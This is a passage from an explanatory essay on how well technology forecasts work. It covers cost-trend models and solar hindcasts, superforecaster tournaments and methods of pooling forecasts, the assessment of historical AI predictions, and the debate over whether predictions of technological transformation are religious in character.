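With K = 0.15 and ten past changes (m = 10), the variance at two years is 0.15² × 2.4. The standard deviation is its square root, 0.23. Since y is a logarithm, this corresponds to a factor of e^0.23, or about 1.26. At ten years the variance is 0.15² × 20 and the factor is 1.96. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall within one standard deviation, so her ten-year forecast should have about a one-in-three chance of being wrong by more than a factor of about two.

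Suppose the technology costs $100 today and μ is −0.10. The median forecast for ten years ahead is $37. The two-thirds range runs from $19 to $72, the 95% range runs from $10 to $137, and there is about a 7% chance that the technology will cost more than $100. A line through $37 doesn't show these ranges or that chance. Someone who plans a factory around the line doesn't know how often such plans fail, and a critic who sees a price of $60 can't tell whether the method has failed or the price has varied as expected.

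The formula also shows why long-range forecasts need long records. When the forecast horizon t equals the record length m, uncertainty about the drift adds as much to the variance as all the future shocks. At longer horizons it adds more than the shocks do, because its contribution grows with the square of the horizon.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies. For each starting year they averaged the last five yearly changes, extended that average by up to 20 years and compared it with the actual prices, which gave them 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it allows. Farmer and Lafond's explanation is that shocks aren't independent, and that a good or bad year tends to spill into the next. The errors matched the model at nearly every horizon if they assumed that 63% of each shock repeats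 the following year. Applied to the example with K = 0.15 and m = 10, their corrected formula gives wider margins:

| Years ahead | Error factor, independent shocks | Error factor, correlated shocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| 20 | 3.20 | 4.75 |

With correlated shocks, the chance that the $100 technology will be more expensive in ten years rises from 7% to 13%.

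Farmer and Lafond chose a correlation of 63% because it matched the forecast errors. When they estimated the correlation directly from the price records, they got only about 25%, and they say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified. The margins are therefore better understood as a summary of how wrong such forecasts have been than as a consequence of a proven theory. That summary may be more useful for deciding how far to trust a forecast.

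The hindcasts also bear on Popper's objection. Farmer and Lafond found that errors shrank as they lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16. If rates of improvement changed often, forecasts based on only the last few years would have done better. Some trends did break, and the measured errors include those breaks, but the breaks were not common or large enough to make the forecasts useless. At horizons beyond about 11 years, progress was on average slightly slower than the trend.

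Technologies that improve quickly are less predictable. For American milk, K is 0.02, so a ten-year forecast from ten past changes has an error factor of only 1.09 in the simple model. For DNA sequencing, K is 0.83 and the error factor is about 41. But the cost of sequencing was falling fast enough to drop by a factor of more than 4,000 in ten years if the trend held. A forecaster could be fairly sure of a huge fall but have little idea of its exact size.

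### The record on solar power

Solar panels cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013 they cost $0.82. From 1980 onward the price had fallen by about 10% a year, and the yearly changes in its logarithm had a standard deviation of 0.15. Farmer and Lafond used this record to forecast prices up to 2030. Their model's median forecast for 2030 is about $0.15 per watt, with a roughly 5% chance that panels will cost at least as much that year as they did in 2013.

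Other forecasters expected much slower progress. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) looked at 2,905 projections of solar costs from nine teams, whose models of energy and the economy inform international climate policy. On average, the teams projected that the cost of solar systems would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and every projection was below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year.

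Over ten years these differences become very large. At 2.6% a year, the cost falls by 23%, and at 15% it falls by 80%. The average projection for 2020 was therefore too high by a factor of almost four, and even a fall of 6% a year would have left it too high by a factor of 2.7. Someone who had simply extended the 10% trend in panel prices would have been too high by a factor of about 1.9. That is a large error too, but the random-walk model says to expect errors of about that size over ten years. (The comparison is a little generous to the trend, because panels had been getting cheaper faster than the rest of a solar installation.)

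Way and colleagues blame the poor projections largely on limits that modellers had added by hand. Many of the models used Wright's law, but with a floor below which costs could not fall, or a cap on how fast people could install panels. The modellers added these limits because cheaper solar power leads to more installation, which makes solar power cheaper still, and a model that leaves this feedback unlimited can produce implausibly sudden change. But real costs repeatedly fell below the floors. The modellers intend their results as projections of what would happen under certain assumptions, not as forecasts, but governments still use them to plan.

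In Way and colleagues' hindcasts with Wright's law, most later costs of solar power, wind power and batteries fell inside the 95% ranges. The forecasts for electrolysers, which make hydrogen, were less accurate because the price record was short and erratic. These hindcasts again used the actual later production figures. More convincingly, Way and colleagues cite a 2010 forecast of 2020 solar costs, based on Wright's law, that was far more accurate than the models' projections from the same period.

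Trend models also predicted energy technology costs better than experts did. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared earlier expert cost estimates for six energy technologies with forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws. The trend forecasts' medians were closer to the actual costs in 2019, and their ranges included those costs more often. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the trend models. Reviews of older forecasts had already found experts overconfident, as Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*.

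One reason may be that experts don't want to look foolish. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they forecast an 80% fall in prices over ten years, even though solar prices have fallen that much. He also warned that shortages of materials could still limit how far prices fall, and solar prices did rise in early 2021 when polysilicon became expensive.

Every method in the comparison by Meng and colleagues, including trend extrapolation, underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. They think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector as governments adopted policies to support clean technology. In a press release from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, one of them cautions that the study covers one period and a group of related technologies. If the same policies made solar panels, wind turbines and batteries cheaper, the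 three technologies aren't independent successes for trend extrapolation. Most of the evidence in favour of trends also comes from one circle of researchers. Farmer co-wrote four of these studies, and Way co-wrote the one comparing trends with expert forecasts.

Trends in cost have been more reliable than trends in use. Farmer and Lafond also extended the growth of solar energy, then 42.5% a year, and projected that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They gave no margin of error and warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential path. With a year to go, solar power is still far from that share. They noted that the same method, applied in 1980, would have given a far more optimistic forecast for nuclear power than it did when they wrote.

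### Did forecasts make the trends come true?

Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who thought Moore's law was just "a set of industry expectations and goals". Chip companies and their suppliers published shared roadmaps with target dates for each new generation of chips. A company that expected its rivals to meet the next date had to spend enough to meet it too, and a supplier could develop new equipment knowing that customers would be ready to buy it.

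Something similar can happen without a roadmap. Lafond and colleagues mention a theory that experience lowers costs mainly because firms that have produced a lot expect to produce more. A process that saves one cent per unit would save $10 for a firm that plans to sell a thousand units, but $10 million for one that plans to sell a billion. A forecast of rising sales can therefore lead to the research that makes the product cheaper.

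Expectations can't be the whole explanation, though. If Kurzweil's 49 machines are representative, computing was getting cheaper at an exponential rate for decades before Moore made his prediction about transistors. Many chemicals, and beer in Japan, also became steadily cheaper, and nobody suggests that brewers were trying to keep up with a well-known law. Optimism alone doesn't lower costs either. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three, while the actual cost rose.

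A forecast that helps make itself come true can still be accurate, but only while people believe it and can afford to act on it. Anyone extending such a trend should therefore check whether firms are still investing as much as the next step requires. The success of Moore's law is also weaker evidence about technologies whose makers don't coordinate around a forecast.

### Were the trends chosen because they lasted?

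Moore's law is famous because it held for so long. If transistor counts had stopped doubling in 1980, hardly anyone would now cite them as evidence that technology is predictable. Testing dozens of technologies at once reduces this selection bias but doesn't remove it.

Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten years of unbroken data, provided the product stayed comparable throughout. People are less likely to keep such records for products that failed. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity, because their costs showed no statistically significant improvement. They judged this from the complete records, which someone forecasting at the time would not have had. A forecaster who extended an early fall in the price of one of these 13 might have been badly wrong, and the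 test excludes such errors.

The sample is also less varied than a reader might expect of 53 technologies. Farmer and Lafond class 39 of them as chemicals, and much of the data on these comes from a 1972 book, so it ends just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the cost of making many of them. Only nine technologies have records long enough to test even one 20-year forecast. About a fifth of all 6,391 forecasts concern the price of American milk, because its record runs for 79 years. Farmer and Lafond found that their main results held when they gave each technology equal weight, and when they removed half the technologies at random. Those checks show that the results don't depend on milk, but they don't test whether the results apply to technologies outside the database.

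Researchers can also choose what to measure. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, looked for a long-term trend in infantry weapons, from medieval bows to assault rifles. Projectile energy followed no regular path over the centuries, so they combined projectile mass, speed, range and rate of fire into one index, and searched for the weights and the type of growth curve that fitted best. The result was a smooth, accelerating trend about 800 years long. They say openly that they were looking for regularity, and they don't claim that the index measures how good a weapon is. But a trend found by searching for a smooth curve needs to be tested on data not used in the search.

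Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that extended trends in technology and noted that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. This choice can be hard because an exponential and an S-curve can look almost identical until growth starts to slow.

Way and colleagues, who rely heavily on trends, say that the vast majority of technologies have not become cheaper after inflation. Capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, for example, costs as much as it did when companies began doing it fifty years ago. The good results apply to a select group of technologies that have already been improving for years. A forecaster with a long price record can usually tell whether a technology belongs to that group. With only three or four years of data, she is partly guessing. A machine that nobody has built has no record to extend,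 so she has to rely on someone's judgement.

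## The case for informed judgement

People who forecast by judgement disagree about whose judgement to trust. Philip Tetlock and his collaborators favour practised generalists, who state probabilities, start from base rates and revise their estimates often. The programmer Dan Luu, who has graded many old predictions, thinks deep knowledge of the field matters most.

### The Good Judgment Project

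The experts in Tetlock's first project had trouble beating simple base rates. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a forecasting tournament to see whether anyone could do better. Five university groups competed, and Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, was the most accurate in each of the first two years.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe experiments they ran in the tournament. More than 2,000 volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. They could revise each forecast until the question closed, after 102 days on average. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and with or without training. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look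 for a reference class, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers named the top 2% (60 people) superforecasters and put them in teams of their own.

The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, halved to match the modern scale. Someone who gave equal odds to every possible answer that year would have scored about 0.27, based on a figure in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

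| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week a question was open as untrained people working alone were in the last week. If superforecasters had only been lucky in the first year, their scores should have fallen towards the average in the second, but they didn't. According to AI Impacts, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

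It's less clear how much of this was talent. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and they could argue with other superforecasters. The experiment had no comparison group of equally good forecasters who stayed in ordinary teams.

Frequent revision seems to matter. When people said they were 100% sure in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, and many never revised their estimate. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, found that the most accurate forecasters updated more often and spent longer on each question. They also scored higher on tests of reasoning, open-mindedness and political knowledge, so these generalists knew a good deal about their subject.

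Good habits can still lead to a bad score on a single question. In 2011, forecasters had to predict whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, which matched how often such clashes had happened in past four-month periods, and lowered the figure as weeks passed without one. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with broken glass. The death counted, and trained teams scored 0.72, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone.

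Most of the project's forecasts had horizons of one to six months, as Muehlhauser notes in his essay for Open Philanthropy. He also cites an unpublished project report on, roughly, how often forecasters gave the correct answer a probability above 50%. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and about as well as they did at 125 days. Muehlhauser says this is compatible with their accuracy falling fairly slowly at longer horizons. But the 375-day scores could come only from questions that stayed open for more than a year, so the two figures are based on partly different questions. Neither figure is much evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2050 would be.

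### Pooling forecasts

Tournament organisers usually combine many people's probabilities by taking the mean or the median, because individual errors partly cancel out. The Good Judgment Project's best method also gave some forecasters and more recent forecasts extra weight, and then pushed the pooled probability closer to 0 or 1. Forecasters call this last step extremising. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

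t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the pooled probability and the exponent a sets how far to push it. If p is 0.7 and a is 2, the result is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.84

One reason to extremise the mean forecast, or move it closer to 0% or 100%, is that errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. If the evidence justifies 90%, a forecaster can be too high by at most 10 points but too low by as much as 90, so random errors pull the mean towards the middle. The median doesn't have this problem, so Baron and colleagues were puzzled to find that extremising improved it as well.

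Their explanation is that each forecaster stays cautious because she knows she is missing some evidence, although the group may have that evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the two pieces are independent, someone who had both should multiply the odds, which gives 49 to 9, or 84%. An exponent of 2 gives the same result. But if both people had read the same article, the right answer would still be 70%.

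The best exponent therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. On 80 of the tournament's questions, Baron and colleagues compared people who rated themselves more expert on a question with those who rated themselves less expert. The best exponent for the mean was 2.43 for the more expert group and 3.08 for the less expert group, as we would expect if people who think they know less make more cautious forecasts. Extremising cut the less expert group's Brier score by 29%, which made it slightly better than the more expert group's.

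But Baron and colleagues chose these exponents after the answers were known. A forecaster who has to choose one in advance can easily make her forecast worse. Moving from 70% to 84% improves her expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 77% of the time. In later work the researchers found cases where the best exponent was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the related objection that extremising gives whoever pools the forecasts another number to choose freely.

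These problems are worse for transformative technology, because there are few past answers from which to estimate the exponent and people often rely on the same few arguments. If twenty people each say 70% after reading the same book, their agreement does not justify raising the combined forecast to 84%.

### People who know the field

Luu began with a Wikipedia list of futurists, none of whom scored above 10% by his grading, and then looked for people who had done better. One was the software engineer Steve Yegge, who published nine predictions about his industry in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years. Luu gave him 4.5 out of 9 for the predictions as written, and seven or eight if getting the direction right is enough. Yegge's main error was expecting Lisp-based programming languages to take over. He read a lot about his trade, noticed what people in it were starting to talk about,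 and had access to knowledge inside Amazon and Google, but he had no grand theory of the future.

Luu's other main example is a set of 1990s Microsoft memos made public through the legal case against the company, including Nathan Myhrvold's "Road Kill on the Information Highway" (1993) and Bill Gates's "The Internet Tidal Wave" (1995). Microsoft's executives foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other software, as Windows was, and could matter more than any operating system. They also worked out how Microsoft might fail to control it, which is what happened. Because the memos give few dates, Luu couldn't score them as he had scored the futurists. He judged their general picture about as accurate as Yegge's, and more impressive because it was more ambitious.

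Luu found the memos eerily prescient until he joined Google in 2013 and saw how much was obvious from the inside. He thinks Google's data should have made the importance of mobile phones clear by 2010. Yet in 2016, quite a few start-ups that depended on mobile users still had no app, and their websites were unusable on a phone.

He also gives the counterexample of Steve Ballmer, who was running Microsoft when the iPhone came out and said there was "no chance" of it gaining significant market share. Ballmer and his colleagues were as well informed as Microsoft's leaders had been a decade earlier, so inside knowledge is not enough.

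Luu's evidence also has a selection problem, which he admits. He chose his successful predictors from memory, already knowing they had done well. The problem is less serious for Yegge, who went on making good predictions after Luu first noticed him, some of which came true for the reasons he had given. The memos are weaker evidence. Executives at Novell, IBM and Sun presumably knew the computer industry well too, but Luu thinks they had a much less effective vision of its future. A fairer test would be to collect old memos from all these companies and grade them without regard to which companies prospered.

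Luu found that he largely agreed with Tetlock's *Superforecasting* about what works in forecasting, such as digging into the details of a subject and learning from past mistakes. The choice between generalists and insiders matters most when a forecast is about a big change. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against rash claims. Luu points out that someone who forecasts this way won't predict a big change until it is already very likely. An insider may see it earlier, but people who expect a technology to change the world are also more likely to work on it.

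### Taking a prediction apart

Before deciding whom to trust, it helps to find out which parts of a prediction depend on judgement at all. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, offer a scheme for doing this. They start by asking what type of prediction it is:

- A timeline gives a date for some milestone.
- A scenario describes what will follow if certain conditions hold.
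- A plan claims that a particular course of action will succeed.
- The remaining type covers claims about obstacles or about the field as a whole, such as that nobody can build AI without a new theory of knowledge.

Next they reduce the prediction to a claim that could turn out false, and look for assumptions its author left unstated. For predictions based on a historical pattern, they suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently. The economist Robin Hanson, for instance, used the timing of past revolutions, such as farming and industry, to estimate when the next one will come. But industry might have developed much later if Europe had lacked large coal reserves, so the pattern could be partly accidental.

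They also ask whether reaching the goal takes only hard work or also a new idea. Engineers could predict fairly well how fast chips would improve, but in 2014 nobody knew how to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers.

Finally, they use a list by the psychologist James Shanteau to ask whether experts in the field have had a chance to become good at this kind of judgement. Experts tend to do well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and when they find out whether they were right, preferably soon. They do badly on unique problems with little or no feedback.

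Armstrong and colleagues apply these ideas to the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence". Its organisers, including the mathematician Claude Shannon, wanted to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They thought ten people could make a "significant advance" on at least one of these in two months. This prediction is a plan based mainly on expert judgement, and it is hard to check strictly because the organisers didn't define a significant advance.

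The unstated assumptions are more revealing. The organisers had repeatedly turned hard problems into simple models that worked, and they seem to have assumed that this would continue. They also seem to have assumed that what is easy for people would be easy for machines, so a computer that could do difficult mathematics could soon learn ordinary language. A leading computer of the time, the IBM 701, had only 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected such a machine to think was assuming that most of the human brain's processing was unnecessary.

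The organisers had plenty of experience of what computers could do, but nobody had any feedback from trying to build a thinking machine. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the proposal was very wrong, although it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available in 1955. Machines now use language well, but this took more than sixty years to achieve.

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, predicted that the optimism about AI would fade, partly because computers couldn't handle the ambiguity of human language. He was right about the decades that followed. Yet Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable than Dreyfus by all reasonable measures. Their scheme for assessing predictions is better at finding where a prediction might fail than at identifying which forecaster to believe.

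Shanteau's list isn't decisive either. Mellers and colleagues noted in 2015 that world politics changes constantly and feedback is slow, but some people in the tournament still forecast consistently better than others. A likely reason is that the tournament gave them clear questions and a score within months. Forecasters of distant events have no such score to learn from.

### Rewarding accuracy before the answer is known

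Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose paying forecasters to predict one another's forecasts. Organisers recruit people with strong records, split them into two separate teams, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to try hard to find the truth does best by trying hard to find it too.

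Karger and colleagues give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match, so they could win by all saying zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and that it leads everyone who does it to the same answer, they can win only by doing it themselves.

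The researchers tested the idea by asking about 1,300 people to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win a prize whatever they answered. People trying to match the panel were about as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy, and more accurate than the third group. The matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group on a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes they thought possible. This is good evidence that the method gets people to make an effort, but a panel of superforecasters could be expected to do well on these questions.

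Forecasters might be lazy, collude with a friend on the other team, or ignore information they think the other team lacks. Large teams discourage ignoring information, because someone on the other team will probably find it. If each of fifty people independently has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Keeping team membership anonymous makes collusion harder.

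A more serious danger is that a forecaster expects the others to be biased and copies their bias. In the mathematical model that Karger and colleagues use, she cares both about being right and about matching the others, so she reports a weighted average of the two. Suppose she thinks a disaster has a 10% chance of happening but expects the others to say 2%, and the prize makes matching three times as important to her as being right. She will report

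(1 × 10% + 3 × 2%) / 4 = 4%

A bigger prize would give her more reason to work hard, but it would also move her answer closer to 2%. This problem does not arise in the model because of its assumption that everyone's information is right on average. Karger and colleagues defend the method by noting that superforecasters were well calibrated in earlier tournaments, but that record comes mostly from short-range questions.

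In the 2022 tournament on extinction risks, the median estimate for AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Reciprocal scoring might well have rewarded two teams of superforecasters for answers near their group's median, and two teams of AI experts could have earned the same prizes for answers near theirs.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, still think the method is worth using, even if it improves judgement only one to five years ahead, because so many lives are at stake. Another approach is to score people on questions that resolve soon and give more weight to the long-range forecasts of those who score best. But *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute's analysis of the 2022 tournament's first 38 resolved questions, found no correlation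 between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so short-range scores gave little help in choosing between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

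## The case that predictions of transformation are religious, and the replies

Some critics think that people who expect technology to save or destroy the world are retelling an old religious story. These critics see no point in choosing between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, because putting a percentage on the story doesn't make it a forecast.

### From Eden to superintelligence

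In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced the link between technology and religion back more than a thousand years. He writes that he means the title phrase "literally and historically", in a passage reprinted in The Frailest Thing's *Revisiting “The Religion of Technology”*. He thinks technology and religion grew up together, and that many engineers still hold religious hopes without realising it. George Scialabba's *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan* contrasts the book with a famous 1896 history of the "warfare" between science and theology.

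Medieval Christians believed that Adam had lost his perfection and his rule over nature at the Fall. In the ninth century the philosopher John Scotus Erigena argued that the mechanical arts could help people recover some of what Adam had lost. The thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon thought that progress in these arts was also a sign that the kingdom of God was near. Noble follows the idea to Francis Bacon, who wanted science to restore Adam's dominion, and on to atomic weapons, space flight, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering. His American examples include the crew of the first manned mission to the moon, who read the opening of Genesis to listeners on Earth, and Buzz Aldrin, who took communion on the moon.

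In *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2008) found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief in popular science books on robotics and AI: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings into purified bodies fit to live there. In the modern version of this transformation, people move their minds into machines. He later argued, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, that such beliefs result from the apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture.

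The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru extend the charge to the AI industry. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These overlapping movements range from transhumanism, the wish to overcome the body's limits through technology, to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres calls TESCREAL a "secular religion" that has shaped every major AI company. It promises immortality, a paradise without suffering and a home among the stars, and people who die too early can have their bodies frozen in the hope of resurrection.

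The science writer Adam Becker makes a similar case against Silicon Valley's billionaires in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He thinks their plans for superintelligence and space colonies appeal to them partly as an escape from death, and argues that many of the plans are physically unrealistic.

Other critics call all this "the rapture of the nerds". Many evangelicals believe in the Rapture, when Christ will lift the faithful to heaven. The critics are targeting the idea of the Singularity, a moment when machines overtake human intelligence and start to change the world faster than people can follow. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

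These writers often treat three claims as one: that the predictions descend from religion, that they have the same structure as religious prophecy, and that people believe them for comfort or status. Any one of these claims could be true of a prediction without the others, and each bears differently on whether the prediction is true.

### Descent from religion

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objects that Noble's history offers no statistics on what technologists believe, and notes that Noble himself admits most researchers in AI and artificial life professed to be agnostics or atheists. Noble treats a biologist's description of the human genome as a "grail" as a sure sign of medieval Christian influence. The reviewer replies that, by the same reasoning, space missions called Mercury and Apollo would show that NASA believed in the Roman and Greek gods. Christian belief in a coming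 millennium also does little to explain Japanese inventions or Soviet rockets.

In Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”*, the reviewer suspects that people wanted better tools regardless of religion and justified them in whatever terms their culture respected. A medieval inventor who didn't connect his work with true religion risked accusations of worldliness or even magic.

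Even if Noble is right about every case, a religious motive doesn't make a prediction wrong. According to him, Samuel Morse invented the telegraph to spread the Christian message. George Boole, whose algebra underlies digital computers, thought that studying the mind brought people closer to God. Both the telegraph and the algebra still worked. Someone who predicted in 1844 that news would soon cross a continent in minutes would have been right, whatever Morse hoped to achieve.

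Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. A person can get an idea from scripture, a dream or a novel and then test it properly. A record of computer prices, for example, is the same evidence whatever the religion of the person who collected it. To use Noble's history against a prediction, a critic has to show that its religious origin took the place of evidence.

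### A coming date, salvation or doom, and an elect

The structural parallels are easier to see. First Things' *The "Rapture" and the "Singularity" Have Much in Common* lists eight, including a specific moment of change, the defeat of death, immortal bodies, an age of peace, and animals that no longer prey on one another (some transhumanists hope to make animals into moral agents). Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* likens fears of superintelligence to the arrival of Gog and Magog, a final crisis before redemption in Jewish thought. Believers can also see themselves as an elect, the few who understand what is coming. Some write creeds. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) quotes a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in which "We believe in evolution" appears twice.

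Naming a specific moment, one item on the First Things list, shouldn't count against a prediction, because people need one to score a forecast. If critics treat dates as a sign of religion, they penalise people for making claims that others can check.

The other features may still be evidence, and Bayes' theorem shows how much. Suppose someone gives a prediction of transformation a 30% chance of being true before considering how religious it looks. Suppose also that 60% of true predictions of this kind promise salvation or doom and have an elect, compared with 80% of false ones. These percentages are invented for the example. Out of 1,000 such predictions, 300 are true, and 180 of those have the religious features. Of the 700 false ones, 560 have them. The chance that a prediction with these features is true is therefore

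180 / (180 + 560) ≈ 24%

So the resemblance lowers the probability from 30% to 24%. If the prediction had none of the features, the same figures would raise it to 46%.

The probability depends heavily on how often true predictions look religious. If only 10% of them did, it would fall to about 5%. Nobody has measured this share, and there are few true predictions of transformation to measure it from. But there is reason to think it isn't tiny, because anything that transforms the world will probably cure or kill a lot of people. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a single bomb of a new type might destroy a port. Only a small circle of physicists understood the danger, and they were right. Warnings about climate change often come with guilt, a day of reckoning and a call to mend our ways, yet the planet has warmed much as scientists projected in the 1970s.

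Counting each parallel separately would also be a mistake. If all eight items on the list were independent, and each were 60% likely to appear in a true prediction and 80% likely to appear in a false one, finding all eight would lower the probability that a prediction is true from 30% to about 4%. But the defeat of death and immortal bodies are nearly the same item, and predictions that include them usually include a world without suffering too, so most of the apparent evidence is repetition.

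The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that TESCREAL is "highly polemical" and leaves out parts of AI's history that don't fit. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label explains anything about the people it covers. According to Brennan, Andreessen expects AI to be transformative in the way the internet was, while many AI safety advocates think it could kill everyone or give them immortality and unlimited wealth. Someone could believe Andreessen's forecast and reject the others. Treating these forecasts as one religion makes it harder to see that they need different evidence.

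### Believing for comfort or status

The claim about motives is the most damaging of the three, if it is true. If people would expect a technological paradise whatever the facts were, their expectation is no evidence that it is coming. Similarly, you can't learn the temperature from a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees, even if it happens to be 20 degrees outside.

Suppose 80% of researchers would say that human-level AI is near if it were, and 40% would say so if it weren't. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that it's near should raise that to 46% after hearing one researcher say so. If comfort or ambition leads 80% to say so in both cases, the estimate should stay at 30% and not fall, because the researcher's statement is then no evidence either way. Any arguments and data she offers need separate assessment, since other people can check them without trusting her.

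There is some direct evidence of such motives. Torres, who left an evangelical upbringing and became a transhumanist, has acknowledged that the movement filled "a religion-shaped hole". Money can be a motive too. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, uses its page for *The TESCREAL Bundle* to mock chief executives who say utopia will arrive any day now, at a price of seven trillion dollars. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the science journalist John Horgan wondered whether Ray Kurzweil still believed his own predictions or was using them to sell books, lectures and health supplements.

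Horgan's better argument concerns the brain's complexity and doesn't depend on Kurzweil's motives. Kurzweil had said that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the compressed genome that specifies it takes up only about 50 million bytes. Horgan replied that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding deeper levels of complexity, and that ten years after the first draft of the human genome, medicine had gained little from it.

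Still, some claims about motives have consequences that researchers can test.

### Do the dates fall just inside the predictor's lifetime?

If people predict the Singularity because they are afraid of dying, they should expect it to arrive just in time to save them. Kevin Kelly, then an editor at *Wired*, named this idea the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. According to a secondhand account in AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes collected public predictions that people would upload their minds to computers and found that every predicted date matched the year the predictor would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data.

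In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala ran a test that others could check. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had found 257 predictions about AI in the literature since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single date, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. For 55 of them, he and Sotala could also estimate when the predictor would die, and they measured the gap between that date and the predicted one.

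Only 12 of the 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the law didn't hold. They didn't say how many would fall in that ten-year range by chance. If the dates were spread evenly over the thirty years before and after each person's expected death, roughly nine would, which is not many fewer than the actual 12.

A second test uses the predictors' ages. Under the law, people who expect to live to 80 should predict AI in about fifty years if they are 30, and in about twenty if they are 60. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted time to AI, which is practically zero. The two tests are not independent, because they use versions of the same dataset.

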